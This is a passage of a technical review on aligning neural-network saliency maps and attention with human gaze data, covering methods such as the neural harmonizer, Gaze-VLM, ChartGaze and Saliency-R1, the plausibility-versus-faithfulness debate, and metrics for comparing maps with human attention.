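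Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the idea to image classifiers with far more human data. Their neural harmonizer uses mouse clicks from ClickMe, a game in which players reveal the parts of a picture that seem important while a neural network tries to name the object. The game produced maps for 196,499 images.

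Before training anything, Fel and colleagues compared 84 existing networks with the ClickMe maps. They divided each network's rank correlation by 0.66, the agreement between two halves of the players, so a score of 100% means that a network matches people as well as they match each other. Networks became more human-like as accuracy rose, up to a point, and then less so. DenseNet121 scored highest at 38%, while ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored only 22%. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than the average of all ClickMe maps, which is in effect a centre prior.

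The harmonizer's map is the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel. The method compares this map with the human map at several scales, using increasingly blurred and shrunken copies of both. It rescales each copy to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then keeps only the positive values, so the comparison covers only areas brighter than average. The training loss combines the distance between the maps with the usual classification loss and a penalty on large weights.

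Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. The vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and relates them through attention, improved most. Its alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, or from a raw correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48, and its classification accuracy improved by 4%. EfficientNetB0 also became much better aligned, but its accuracy barely improved.

In a behavioural experiment, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its most important pixels visible. The networks classified the same pictures. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose much as people's did, although the training had not aimed at this, whereas the ordinary ViT needed more of the picture. This result is better evidence than the alignment score that the network itself changed, because it depends on the network's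 answers. However, the main experiments don't include a deletion or insertion test of the harmonized networks' maps, so they don't show how well those maps describe the new behaviour.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the trade-off between accuracy and human alignment, using the same kinds of human data. Much of the newer work on explanation-guided training concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

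### Training attention on recorded gaze

Most vision-language models turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers and use attention weights to combine the patches. These weights are easy to read and train, so researchers have returned to supervising attention despite HINT's negative result.

*Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) trains a model on eye-tracking data from first-person videos in Ego4D, a large video collection. The model describes what the camera wearer is doing, or predicts the next two seconds from the previous five. Pani and Yang build each human attention map from about 200 milliseconds of gaze. Because the camera moves, they shift earlier gaze points to follow the scene and drop those whose target is no longer visible.

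They insert an extra attention block between the part of the model that processes images and the part that writes text. The loss adds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to the usual text loss:

D(A, H) = Σᵢ Aᵢ · log(Aᵢ / Hᵢ)

Aᵢ is the share of the model's attention on patch i, and Hᵢ is the share of human gaze. In this direction, the measure mainly penalizes attention to places where people did not look. Suppose four patches receive 49%, 49%, 1% and 1% of the gaze. A model that attends only to the first patch receives a penalty of 0.71, although it misses about half of what people looked at. A model that spreads its attention evenly receives a penalty of 1.27.

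With gaze training, the proportion of the model's ten most attended patches that fell within the human gaze area rose from 42% to 68% on test data. Pani and Yang tried five models and scored their descriptions by how close they were in meaning to reference descriptions. Gaze training raised scores by 8.9 to 10.5 points out of 100 for predicting the future and by 4.9 to 6.9 for describing current activities. Models that had the extra block but were trained with λ = 0 did about as well as the original ones or slightly worse, so the block alone did not cause the gains. A λ of 100 worked best, and 1,000 slightly less well. People who did not know which model had written a description found clearly invented content in 41 of 200 descriptions from the original model and 28 of 200 from the gaze-trained one, a difference that could be due to chance.

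These results cover accuracy and alignment, but none of the main experiments hides the attended patches to see whether the description changes. Attention at this point in a model also calls for caution because the earlier layers have already mixed information between patches. The numbers for a patch that shows a cup may also contain information about the rest of the kitchen, so strong attention to that patch does not prove that the model used only the cup.

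In *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) include a test that changes the image. They recorded the gaze of 32 students answering yes/no questions about charts, which gave 4,638 human attention maps. Their loss adds a squared difference between the model's attention map, averaged over its early layers, and the human one. A pixel at the peak of human attention counts 11 times as much in this term as a pixel nobody looked at.

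Gaze training raised accuracy by 1.19 to 2.56 percentage points over training on the answers alone for three of four models. The fourth, which had already trained on more than 120,000 charts, gained an insignificant 0.18 points. Correlations with human attention maps on held-out data rose from around zero to about 0.4 for all four models.

Salamatian and colleagues then masked either the areas that people had looked at or the rest of the chart, for the model that gained most:

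| Training | Whole chart | Gazed areas masked | Other areas masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 65.36% | 60.14% | 62.85% |
| Answers and gaze | 67.92% | 59.92% | 63.72% |

Masking the areas people looked at lowered the gaze-trained model's score by 8.00 points and the other model's by 5.22. Salamatian and colleagues conclude that the gaze-trained model uses these areas more. The result supports this conclusion, since the model's whole advantage disappears when they are hidden. But masking the other areas also lowered its score more, by 4.20 points against 2.51, so part of the difference may be a greater sensitivity to masking in general. The test also uses the human map to decide what to hide, so it shows that the model relies on the areas people looked at, but not that the model's own attention map ranks areas correctly.

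Two further experiments, both on the smallest model, show that a model can match human attention more closely and still be less accurate. Doubling the width of the blur in the human attention maps raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.49 but lowered accuracy from 63.77% to 61.49%, which is below the 62.58% the model reached without any gaze data. Salamatian and colleagues also tried three other measures of the distance between the maps. All three gave a higher correlation with human attention maps than training without gaze, but accuracy stayed below 62.58%. The accuracy gain from gaze data therefore depends on the details of the loss.

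### Rewarding alignment during reinforcement learning

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with a reward. Its target is a rectangle drawn around the part of the picture that matters for the question, rather than gaze or clicks. It uses 8,080 questions with such rectangles. The models, versions of Qwen2.5-VL with about 3 and 7 billion parameters, write out their reasoning before they answer.

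The saliency map estimates how much each patch directly raised the scores of the words in the answer. It multiplies the attention from reasoning to picture by the attention from answer to reasoning, so it counts only information that passed through the written reasoning. It leaves out indirect effects through other layers, which reduces the computation enough to run it during training. The saliency reward is the share of the map's total saliency that falls inside the rectangle.

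For each question, the model writes eight responses. Each earns up to one point for a correct answer, one for the right format, and one for the share of its saliency that falls inside the rectangle. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. If both are in the right format, a correct answer with 10% of its saliency in the rectangle earns 2.1 points and a wrong one with 90% earns 1.9, so a well-placed map cannot make up for a wrong answer. Between two correct answers in the right format, the one with more of its saliency in the rectangle scores higher.

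For the larger model, the saliency share rose from 19.26% to 30.08%. The same training without the saliency reward raised it to 25.32%, so more than half of the increase came from the rest of the training. Over nine benchmarks, the saliency reward added about 1.5 points of average accuracy, roughly half of which came from a single benchmark about spotting the odd one out. A version trained only on the saliency reward, without any check of its answers, came within 0.6 points of the full method, which suggests that the marked rectangles carry useful information about the task.

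Gong and colleagues test faithfulness more directly than most, but they ran their deletion and insertion tests on the 3-billion-parameter model before saliency training. Their map did as well as or better than established methods on most measures. On captioning data, deleting the top 5% of pixels left 70.96% of the model's normalised confidence, against 76.42% for the next best map. Saliency training then gives the model an incentive to produce well-placed maps, and such an incentive can weaken the link between a map and what the model does.

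In a test reported in an appendix, Gong and colleagues added noise either inside or outside the rectangles. Noise inside them reduced the trained model's accuracy more than the original model's. In every condition the trained model lost at least as many points as the original, so the figures don't support their claim that background noise affected it less. As with ChartGaze, the trained model seems to depend more on the marked areas, and perhaps on the image as a whole.

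### Radiologists' gaze

Medical imaging is an attractive use for this kind of training, because experts know where to look and labelled data are scarce. In *Seeing Like Radiologists*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained CoGaze, a chest X-ray model, on 240,422 images, of which only 1,711 came with radiologists' gaze data. An eye tracker had recorded the radiologists as they dictated their findings, so their gaze can be matched to their speech. The extra loss compares two distributions over the patches of the X-ray: the radiologist's gaze during a passage of speech, and the model's similarity scores between each patch and that passage.

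The researchers then had the model write reports and checked them for 14 types of finding. Adding the gaze loss to a basic version raised the F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms, from 0.507 to 0.522. In the full model, the score rose with the number of gaze recordings, from 0.489 with 18 images to 0.525 with all of them. Replacing the smooth gaze maps with simple on/off masks gave 0.509. These scores measure accuracy. For alignment, the main text provides only example heatmaps, and it includes no experiment that hides the highlighted areas to see whether the report changes.

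The link to speech matters because a radiologist's gaze over a whole reading is a poor guide to any single finding. *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared gaze maps with regions that radiologists had marked for 987 findings. The brightest point of the complete gaze map fell inside the right region in only 40.6% of cases, compared with 50.4% for a map of where each type of finding usually occurs, which used no gaze from the reading. Restricting the gaze to the time around the matching sentence raised the figure to 62.1%, and a small network that learned which fixations belonged to which finding reached 82.5%. A model trained to match the complete gaze map would also learn to focus on places unrelated to the finding it was supposed to explain.

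## Arguments for and against making explanations look right to people

An explanation of a neural network has to show how the network read an X-ray, but even a perfect record of a radiologist's gaze shows only how the radiologist read it. This is a problem for every method that scores a saliency map by its similarity to human attention, and such scoring is common. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers that introduced explanation methods. Of the 181 that tested their method quantitatively, 62 measured plausibility, more than measured any of the other eleven criteria. Jin and colleagues want the field to stop using plausibility as a goal. Its defenders mostly argue for a weaker goal than making maps look like human gaze.

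### The case against

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction. An unconvincing explanation would probably do less harm, because the judge would ignore it.

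They also set rules for testing faithfulness. People should not judge it by looking, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers should not compare explanations with human-provided answers, because those answers show what a model ought to do, and explanations must also cover its mistakes. The same rule applies to human attention maps, so a high correlation with gaze does not show that an explanation is faithful.

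Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, start from the fact that human knowledge about an image is independent of the model. How a plausibility measure scores a saliency map therefore depends on what the network relies on, as well as on whether the map is faithful:

| What the network relies on | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| What people expect | High score | Low score |
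| Something else | Low score | Uncertain |

The measure scores faithful maps higher than unfaithful ones only in the top row, where the network relies on sensible features. To use it as a guide to faithfulness, researchers would already need to know that the network relies on such features, which is what they wanted to learn from the map.

Wang and Wang took a VGG-16 network with random weights, which labelled about 0.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and made changes to each picture, too small to see, that led the network to favour the correct class. The untrained network then labelled 99.96% of the changed pictures correctly, compared with 72.2% for a trained VGG-16 on the original pictures. Grad-CAM maps highlighted the objects neatly for the trained network but not for the untrained one. A plausibility measure would give Grad-CAM a low score for the untidy maps. But the untrained network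 had learned nothing about objects, so a neat outline of a dog would have been misleading.

Their other demonstration is less convincing. In a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, a pixel's contribution to a class score is exactly its weight times its value. Wang and Wang edited the weights so that one corner pixel contributed the same amount to every class score, and more than any other pixel. This raised all the scores equally, so the classifier's answers did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of maps whose brightest point fell on the digit dropped from 100% to 0%. However, a pixel that raises every score equally does not affect whether the classifier answers "7" or "1", so a viewer who wants to know why it chose "7" has good reason to find a bright corner unhelpful.

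Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, add an ethical objection. People explain things to teach, check someone's understanding, assign blame or persuade. Persuasion is the explainer's goal, which the listener may not share. Users of an AI system want to understand its decision, not be persuaded of it, even when it is correct. When the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation resembles a lie more than an innocent mistake. Researchers who fit saliency maps to gaze data may not intend to persuade anyone, but their loss function rewards a human-looking map just as much when the network is wrong.

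The same paper describes how training on human explanations could hide a prejudice. In its invented example, a text model has a selector that picks words from a film review and a classifier that labels the review using only those words. The review praises a film about the history of Iran but complains that it is too short. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so a selector trained on human highlights learns to send the classifier the word "disappointed" instead. The highlight correctly shows which word the classifier received, but it no longer shows the word that drove the decision.

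Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a faithful explanation can still give its reader the wrong idea of how a model works. They studied models that select words from a text and then answer from those words, and tried to guess the answers from the positions of the selected words alone. With four news topics to choose from, they were right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the models used the positions, but it shows that the positions of highlighted words can carry information that no reader would notice.

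### Explanations that people can read

The main argument on the other side is that people need explanations they can read. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that AI researchers mostly follow their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. According to this literature, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A good explainer also takes account of what the listener already believes.

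These findings are a criticism of saliency maps, but matching the maps to gaze does little to address it. Someone who asks why a classifier labeled an image "lemon" instead of "orange" learns almost nothing from a bright patch over the fruit. A human attention map also highlights the fruit without showing which alternative the viewer had in mind. Miller's survey supports explanations that answer the question people are asking, but it gives no particular reason to move the highlights to where people look.

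A more direct defence is that explanations must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful (*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, 2024). Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility on their list of desirable properties because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Easier interpretation is a real benefit, but acceptance is a doubtful one, since a user checking for errors should sometimes reject an explanation.

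Jin and colleagues dispute that an explanation must be plausible to be understood. In their hypothetical example, a classifier distinguishes bees from flies and its explanation highlights an unfamiliar part of the insect. The highlight alone may mean nothing to a viewer, but naming the highlighted feature makes the explanation understandable without making it more plausible. The maps that showed a classifier using hairstyles as a shortcut to distinguish nurses from doctors support their view, because viewers could understand the maps and still think hair was a bad reason for the label.

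Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) give the most careful defence in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. They argue that explanations for practitioners should put "contextual plausibility" ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm. An explanation is contextually plausible if it makes sense in the user's own work. They interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nursing staff wanted concrete examples tied to the patient or the task, and none said they wanted to know how an algorithm worked. The sample was small, and the conversations were mostly about care work and documentation, not heatmaps. The interviews show that some users need explanations in their own terms, but not that human-looking saliency maps would meet that need.

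Meske and colleagues also require an explanation to be faithful to the model, factually true and consistent with professional knowledge, and they do not accept plausibility as a substitute for any of these. An explanation may leave out minor factors, and it may describe the model more coarsely if it makes clear that it is approximating, but it must never give a reason that the model did not use.

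This rule can be applied to each step of HAG-XAI, regardless of how human the finished map looks. A modest blur makes the map coarser, which is acceptable if viewers know the edges are approximate. Counting negative gradients as positive breaks the rule unless a legend explains that brightness means influence in either direction. Giving every object the same total brightness may also break it if viewers read equal brightness as equally strong evidence.

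Plausibility also depends on the expertise of the person judging the explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a doctor may see the flaw in an explanation that convinces a layperson. They add that people give different valid reasons for the same decision, which a single reference explanation cannot represent. Their paper discusses the reasons that language models write for their own answers, but both points also apply to images, where a human attention map pooled from dozens of viewers is a single reference. Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether people can act on them, though they note that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

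### Human data as a guide to a better calculation

Liu and colleagues offer a different defence, that making explanations look human is partly a way to make them more faithful. People searching for vehicles look at the features that identify vehicles, and Liu and colleagues infer from their deletion and insertion scores that a detector may rely on many of the same features. If so, a human attention map contains information about what an accurate saliency map would show, and fitting saliency maps to it can correct errors in their calculation.

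An invented example shows when this works. Suppose that an engineer moves a saliency map halfway towards a human attention map, and that the true shares of the network's reliance are known for two detections:

| | Wheels | Car body | Shadow on road | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attention map | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| **Detection A:** true reliance | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Saliency map | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
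| Adjusted map | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Detection B:** true reliance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Saliency map | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Adjusted map | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In detection A, the network behaves as people would, and the adjustment removes most of the error. In detection B, the network mistakes a shadow for part of a car. The original map showed this clearly, but the adjusted map is four times as far from the truth as the original. HAG-XAI can't average in this way because it has no human attention map for a new image, but its fitted parameters apply the same general preference to every image. The adjustment may therefore fail on the unusual detections that an engineer most wants to examine, even if people and detectors use similar features on average.

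The defence also needs a test of faithfulness that doesn't involve human data, since otherwise nobody could tell which case applies. If researchers trust such a test, they could fit the eight parameters to it directly, without gaze data. Gaze data might still be useful, because deletion and insertion tests have flaws, and a map fitted directly to such a test could score well because of those flaws.

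Jin and colleagues accept teaching a model to use plausible features, as long as its answers improve along with its explanations. A network that learns to recognise cows from the animal itself would qualify. They object to teaching an explanation method to display plausible features, and to choosing one method over another because its maps look more sensible. By this standard, explanation-guided training is legitimate if it changes the network itself, and HAG-XAI can be justified only by its faithfulness.

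### What users can learn from an odd-looking map

According to *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), users can find a model's errors by judging how plausible a faithful explanation is. A map that highlights the edge of a scan instead of the tumour is a warning that the model may be wrong. If researchers adjust the maps until they all highlight the tumour, users lose that warning.

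Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 scans, first alone and then with an AI model's answer and heatmap. The surgeons rated from 0 to 10 how well each highlighted area matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. After adjusting for how easy each scan was, agreement with the model was 17 percentage points higher when the map was plausible. These results fit the idea that plausible maps win acceptance, but a surgeon who had already reached the model's answer would probably also like its map.

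Jin and colleagues also compared 16 explanation methods on five networks that graded tumours. They called a map misleading if most of its highlights lay on the tumour even though the network gave the correct grade a low probability. Methods whose maps were more plausible on average also produced more misleading maps, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a method that puts more brightness on the tumour in every scan will also do so in the scans the network gets wrong. Users need to know how much more often a method's maps look plausible when the network is right than when it is wrong, and the count of misleading maps doesn't measure this.

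In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. Before any adjustment, its saliency maps look plausible in 90% of the right cases and 40% of the wrong ones. A user therefore sees 720 + 80 = 800 plausible maps, and the model is right in 720 of these, or 90%. Of the 200 implausible maps, 80 belong to right answers, or 40%. The maps are informative because a user who starts with 80% confidence in an answer can raise it to 90% after seeing a plausible map or lower it to 40% after seeing an implausible one.

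Now suppose that steering the maps towards human data raises the two rates to 95% and 90%. Alternatively, it might remove technical noise that had made some maps of right answers look odd, and so raise only the first rate, to 98%:

| | Before steering | Steering hides errors | Steering removes noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible maps, right answers | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Plausible maps, wrong answers | 40% | 90% | 40% |
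| Plausible maps overall | 80% | 94% | 86% |
| Chance of a right answer if the map looks plausible | 90% | 81% | 91% |
| Chance of a right answer if the map looks implausible | 40% | 67% | 12% |
| Accuracy of user and model together | 86.0% | 80.2% | 87.9% |

When steering hides errors, a plausible map barely changes the user's confidence, and implausible maps flag only 20 of the 200 wrong answers instead of 120. When steering removes noise, the map becomes a better warning of wrong answers. Overall plausibility rises in both cases, and more in the harmful one, so a higher average similarity to gaze or a higher average rating can't show whether steering hid errors or removed noise.

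The last row assumes that users accept the model's answer when the map looks plausible and otherwise give their own, which is right 70% of the time whether or not the model is. Jin and colleagues prove that if plausibility is unrelated to correctness, the user and model together can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone. The model is then right equally often in accepted and rejected cases, so the combined accuracy is a weighted average of the model's 80% and the user's 70%. They also derive how much more often users must accept right answers than wrong ones for the pair to beat both. With these accuracies, users who accept 40% of the wrong answers must accept more than 65% of the right ones. Users who accept 90% of the wrong answers must accept more than 94.2% of the right ones, and with the steered maps they only just do. In practice the same images often confuse people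 and models, so real gains would probably be smaller.

To find out what steering does, researchers would have to measure plausibility separately for right and wrong outputs, before and after steering, with the same model and images. Typical users who don't know whether the output is right should judge the maps. Similarity to human gaze could replace their judgement only if it tracked what they find odd, and it may often fail to do so. For example, when a model labels a lemon "orange", the map can highlight the fruit, which matches human attention well but gives no hint of the mistake. The researchers would also have to record whether users accept the output, because a map can look odd without changing anyone's decision.

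Such a study needs many errors, but ResNet-50 made only 13 and Xception 16 on the photographs that Liu and colleagues used for classifiers. With 13 errors, an observed rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. Detectors are also difficult to study this way because HAG-XAI builds its map from the objects that the detector found, so a missed pedestrian has no map of its own for people to judge as plausible or not.

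## How closely the maps match human attention

Researchers measure the similarity between a saliency map S and a human attention map H in many ways, and the same pair can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### What each measure rewards

The Pearson correlation is high when both maps are brighter than their own averages in the same places:

r = Σ (S − S̄)(H − H̄) / √( Σ (S − S̄)² · Σ (H − H̄)² )

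It runs from −1 to 1 and rewards the right pattern at any brightness and contrast.

Root mean square error (RMSE) compares the brightness values themselves, and lower is better:

RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ (S − H)² )

If people looked at only a small part of an image, H is dark nearly everywhere, so an almost black saliency map has a low error no matter where its few bright spots are.

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) uses the fixations directly. It rescales the saliency map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the values at the fixated pixels. A score of 0 is chance level, and a score of 1 means that fixated pixels are, on average, one standard deviation above the map's mean. Maps with strong, narrow peaks at fixated locations score well.

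AUC-Judd is the probability that a randomly chosen fixated pixel is brighter in the saliency map than a randomly chosen other pixel, so chance is 0.5. Only the pixels' brightness ranking matters, so a faint difference counts as much as a strong one. Shuffled AUC, a variant, takes the other pixel from places people fixated in other images, which removes the benefit a map gets from being bright in the middle.

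The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence treats each map as a distribution that adds up to 1:

KL = Σ H · log(H / S)

It is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit. In this direction, it gives the heaviest penalty where people looked but the saliency map is dark. Gaze-VLM's training loss uses the opposite direction.

In an invented row of five cells, all the fixations fell in the third cell, and blurring turned them into a human attention map of 0, 0.4, 1, 0.4, 0.

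| Saliency map | Pearson | RMSE | NSS | AUC-Judd | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bright: 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Washed out: 0.6, 0.76, 1, 0.76, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| One bright spot: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 | infinite |
| One cell too far right: 0, 0, 0.4, 1, 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.63 | infinite |

The washed-out map has a perfect correlation, but its RMSE is almost as bad as that of the misplaced map. The single spot has the best NSS and the worst possible KL divergence. (In practice, software adds a tiny constant to avoid infinite values.)

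### HAG-XAI's scores

Liu and colleagues compared saliency maps with human attention maps using Pearson correlation and RMSE. For both classifiers and both gaze tasks, HAG-XAI's maps correlated better with the human maps than Grad-CAM's and Grad-CAM++'s did. With gaze from the explanation task, the correlation rose above 0.7. Xception's maps matched human attention better than ResNet-50's.

For detectors, the correlation was above 0.7 on set B, the images that played no part in the fitting. The paper gives more detail for set A. Three raters judged whether another object partly hid any vehicle in each image (occlusion), and whether darkness, motion blur, shadow or reflections made any vehicle harder to recognise (degradation). The table compares HAG-XAI with FullGrad-CAM++, its closest rival:

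| Images in set A | Yolo-v5s, FullGrad-CAM++ | Yolo-v5s, HAG-XAI | Faster R-CNN, FullGrad-CAM++ | Faster R-CNN, HAG-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded (122) | 0.349 | 0.691 | 0.517 | 0.729 |
| Not occluded (38) | 0.374 | 0.690 | 0.592 | 0.793 |
| Degraded (110) | 0.345 | 0.708 | 0.543 | 0.764 |
| Not degraded (50) | 0.377 | 0.654 | 0.518 | 0.702 |

HAG-XAI had the highest correlation in every condition and roughly doubled it for Yolo-v5s. Plain Grad-CAM reached only 0.05 to 0.11 for Faster R-CNN. RMSE improved much less, from 0.091 to 0.080 for Yolo-v5s and from 0.083 to 0.076 for Faster R-CNN, because the unadjusted maps already had low error when the bright areas were small.

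Liu and colleagues suggest that people and detectors attend to more similar things when vehicles are hard to see, because HAG-XAI's correlations were higher for degraded images. The evidence is weak because the difference was barely significant for Yolo-v5s (p = 0.04) and not significant for Faster R-CNN (p = 0.09), and FullGrad-CAM++'s correlations for Yolo-v5s were lower for degraded images. Viewers may also agree more with one another in a dark scene with little to look at, which would raise the score of any reasonable map.

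HAG-XAI's loss directly rewards correlation with human attention, so a higher correlation mostly confirms that the fitting worked and generalized to new images. Judging whether a correlation of 0.7 is impressive requires knowing which human attention map is the right target and how well a map with no information about the network would correlate with it.

### The target depends on the task

Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, analysed the two tasks behind the classifiers' gaze data, naming an object and explaining its label. They fitted a statistical model to each person's eye movements to describe which regions the person looked at and in what order, then sorted the models into two groups. People in the explorative group looked over wide regions, while those in the focused group stayed on a few features.

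People explored more when explaining an image than when naming it, by about 1.5 standard deviations. How much someone explored in one task did not predict how much they explored in the other (r = 0.16). In Yang and colleagues' pilot study, people explored even more when viewing images freely, and looked more often at things unrelated to the labelled object.

Within the explanation task, the best gaze pattern depended on the purpose of the explanation. The experts rated the explorative group's texts higher for how well they would teach a beginner. But when 124 other people tried to guess the object from the text alone, they succeeded with 63% of the focused group's explanations and 53% of the explorative group's. A benchmark built on explorative gaze therefore favours explanations that teach beginners over those that help people identify the object.

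Qi and colleagues also compared the gaze maps with saliency maps for a ResNet-50. Every saliency method matched gaze from the explanation task better than gaze from the naming task, and matched the explorative group best. They conclude that saliency maps highlight everything relevant to a classifier's decision, much as people do when explaining. But the better match may simply reflect how broad the gaze maps are. People named an object in about a second, which leaves time for only a few fixations, so gaze maps from the naming task are narrower and noisier. A broad saliency map will overlap more with a broad gaze map, regardless of what the network does.

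RISE, the masking method, matched human attention better than Grad-CAM did, and a version corrected for uneven coverage by the random masks did best. Qi and colleagues argue that this is because masking methods directly test cause and effect, which people emphasise in their explanations. However, a control analysis in a footnote weakens this reading. Object outlines drawn by people matched the explorative gaze maps better than Grad-CAM did and about as well as RISE, and only the corrected RISE did better than the outlines. Replacing a Grad-CAM map with an outline of the object would therefore raise the plausibility score while removing all information about the network.

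Yang and colleagues used their human saliency imitator (HSI) to generate human-like maps for 1,000 ImageNet pictures instead of recording new gaze data, and compared these with saliency maps for a ResNet-50. The mean absolute error, the average per-pixel difference in brightness, was 0.44 for RISE, 0.70 for Grad-CAM and 0.89 for guided backpropagation. An error of 0.89 is hard to explain if both maps run from 0 to 1, because they would have to be nearly opposite at almost every pixel. The scaling may have affected the ranking, and they leave a comparison with other measures to later work.

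HSI reached its correlation of 0.88 with real gaze maps without access to a classifier. A simpler version that was not given the label either reached 0.875, presumably because most of these photographs show one obvious object. Both correlations are well above the 0.7 that HAG-XAI exceeded with gaze from the same explanation task, although HSI's target used only gaze from the explorative group.

### The floor and the ceiling

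People tend to look at the middle of pictures, partly because photographers put interesting things there. Any informative saliency map should therefore match human attention better than a centre prior, which highlights the middle of every image. Disagreement between viewers limits how close the match can be, because no single map can perfectly match two people who look at different parts of the same image.

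For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 49 students on 200 photographs of people. In the Describe task, 22 students described the scene, and in the Social task, 27 said what someone in the picture was paying attention to. The researchers also trained four captioning models for these tasks. Each model combined an image processor, either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), with a text generator, either a transformer or an older recurrent design called an LSTM.

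They scored each model's attention map against each student's gaze map by rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pixels. The average correlation between two students was 0.248 in the Describe task and 0.272 in the Social task, and the paper calls these figures the human upper bound. The centre prior was the average gaze map from the other 199 pictures. The table gives scores as percentages of the upper bound, before and after statistically removing what the centre prior could predict:

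| Map | Describe | Describe, centre removed | Social | Social, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| ViT-LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| CNN-Transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| ViT-Transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Centre prior | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| Outlines of people | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |

In the Describe task, the centre prior beat all four trained models. In the Social task, marking every person in the picture beat them all. Each model kept a clearly positive score after the correction, so the models carried some information about the individual image, but much of the apparent agreement came from the middle of the picture. In the Describe task, the correction reduced the score of GBVS, an older program that predicts gaze from visual contrast, from 92% to 21%.

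"Upper bound" is a misleading name for this ceiling, because it measures how well one student's noisy map predicts another's. A score of 94% therefore means that the centre prior predicts where a student looks almost as well as one other student's map does. If each map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, averaging the other 21 students' maps would cancel most of the noise. By a standard formula, this average would correlate with the remaining student's map at about 0.47, roughly twice the centre prior's 0.233.

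The same arithmetic makes raw scores from different studies hard to compare. HAG-XAI's 0.7 is a correlation with a map pooled from dozens of viewers, while Christian and colleagues used one person's map at a time. If the noise behaves as assumed, CNN-LSTM's 0.22 would rise to about 0.42 against a map pooled from all 22 students. Fel and colleagues defined their 100% as the agreement between two halves of a large group of players.

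Liu and colleagues compare HAG-XAI with other saliency methods but give no score for a centre prior. A centre prior would probably do well on their driving scenes, because every trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen and traffic often appears near the centre of a forward-facing camera's view.

A high rank correlation can also hide large differences in how concentrated attention is. The students' gaze concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26 of 196 patches. The LSTM models had the highest scores but spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 patches. Their maps changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did, while the transformer models' maps changed more. Blurring raised every model's score by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the upper bound.

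### Comparing networks and explanation methods

*Bridging Human and Model Attention*, which uses gaze only for testing, compares ResNet-50, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, a design that reads the patches in sequence and carries information forward in a running memory. Twenty-five people without expert knowledge looked at birds in order to identify the species, 20 people viewed faces freely, and one radiologist read chest X-rays. These are the Pearson correlations on test images:

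| Network and explanation method | Birds | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, ScoreCAM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Vision transformer, ViTLRP | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.01 |

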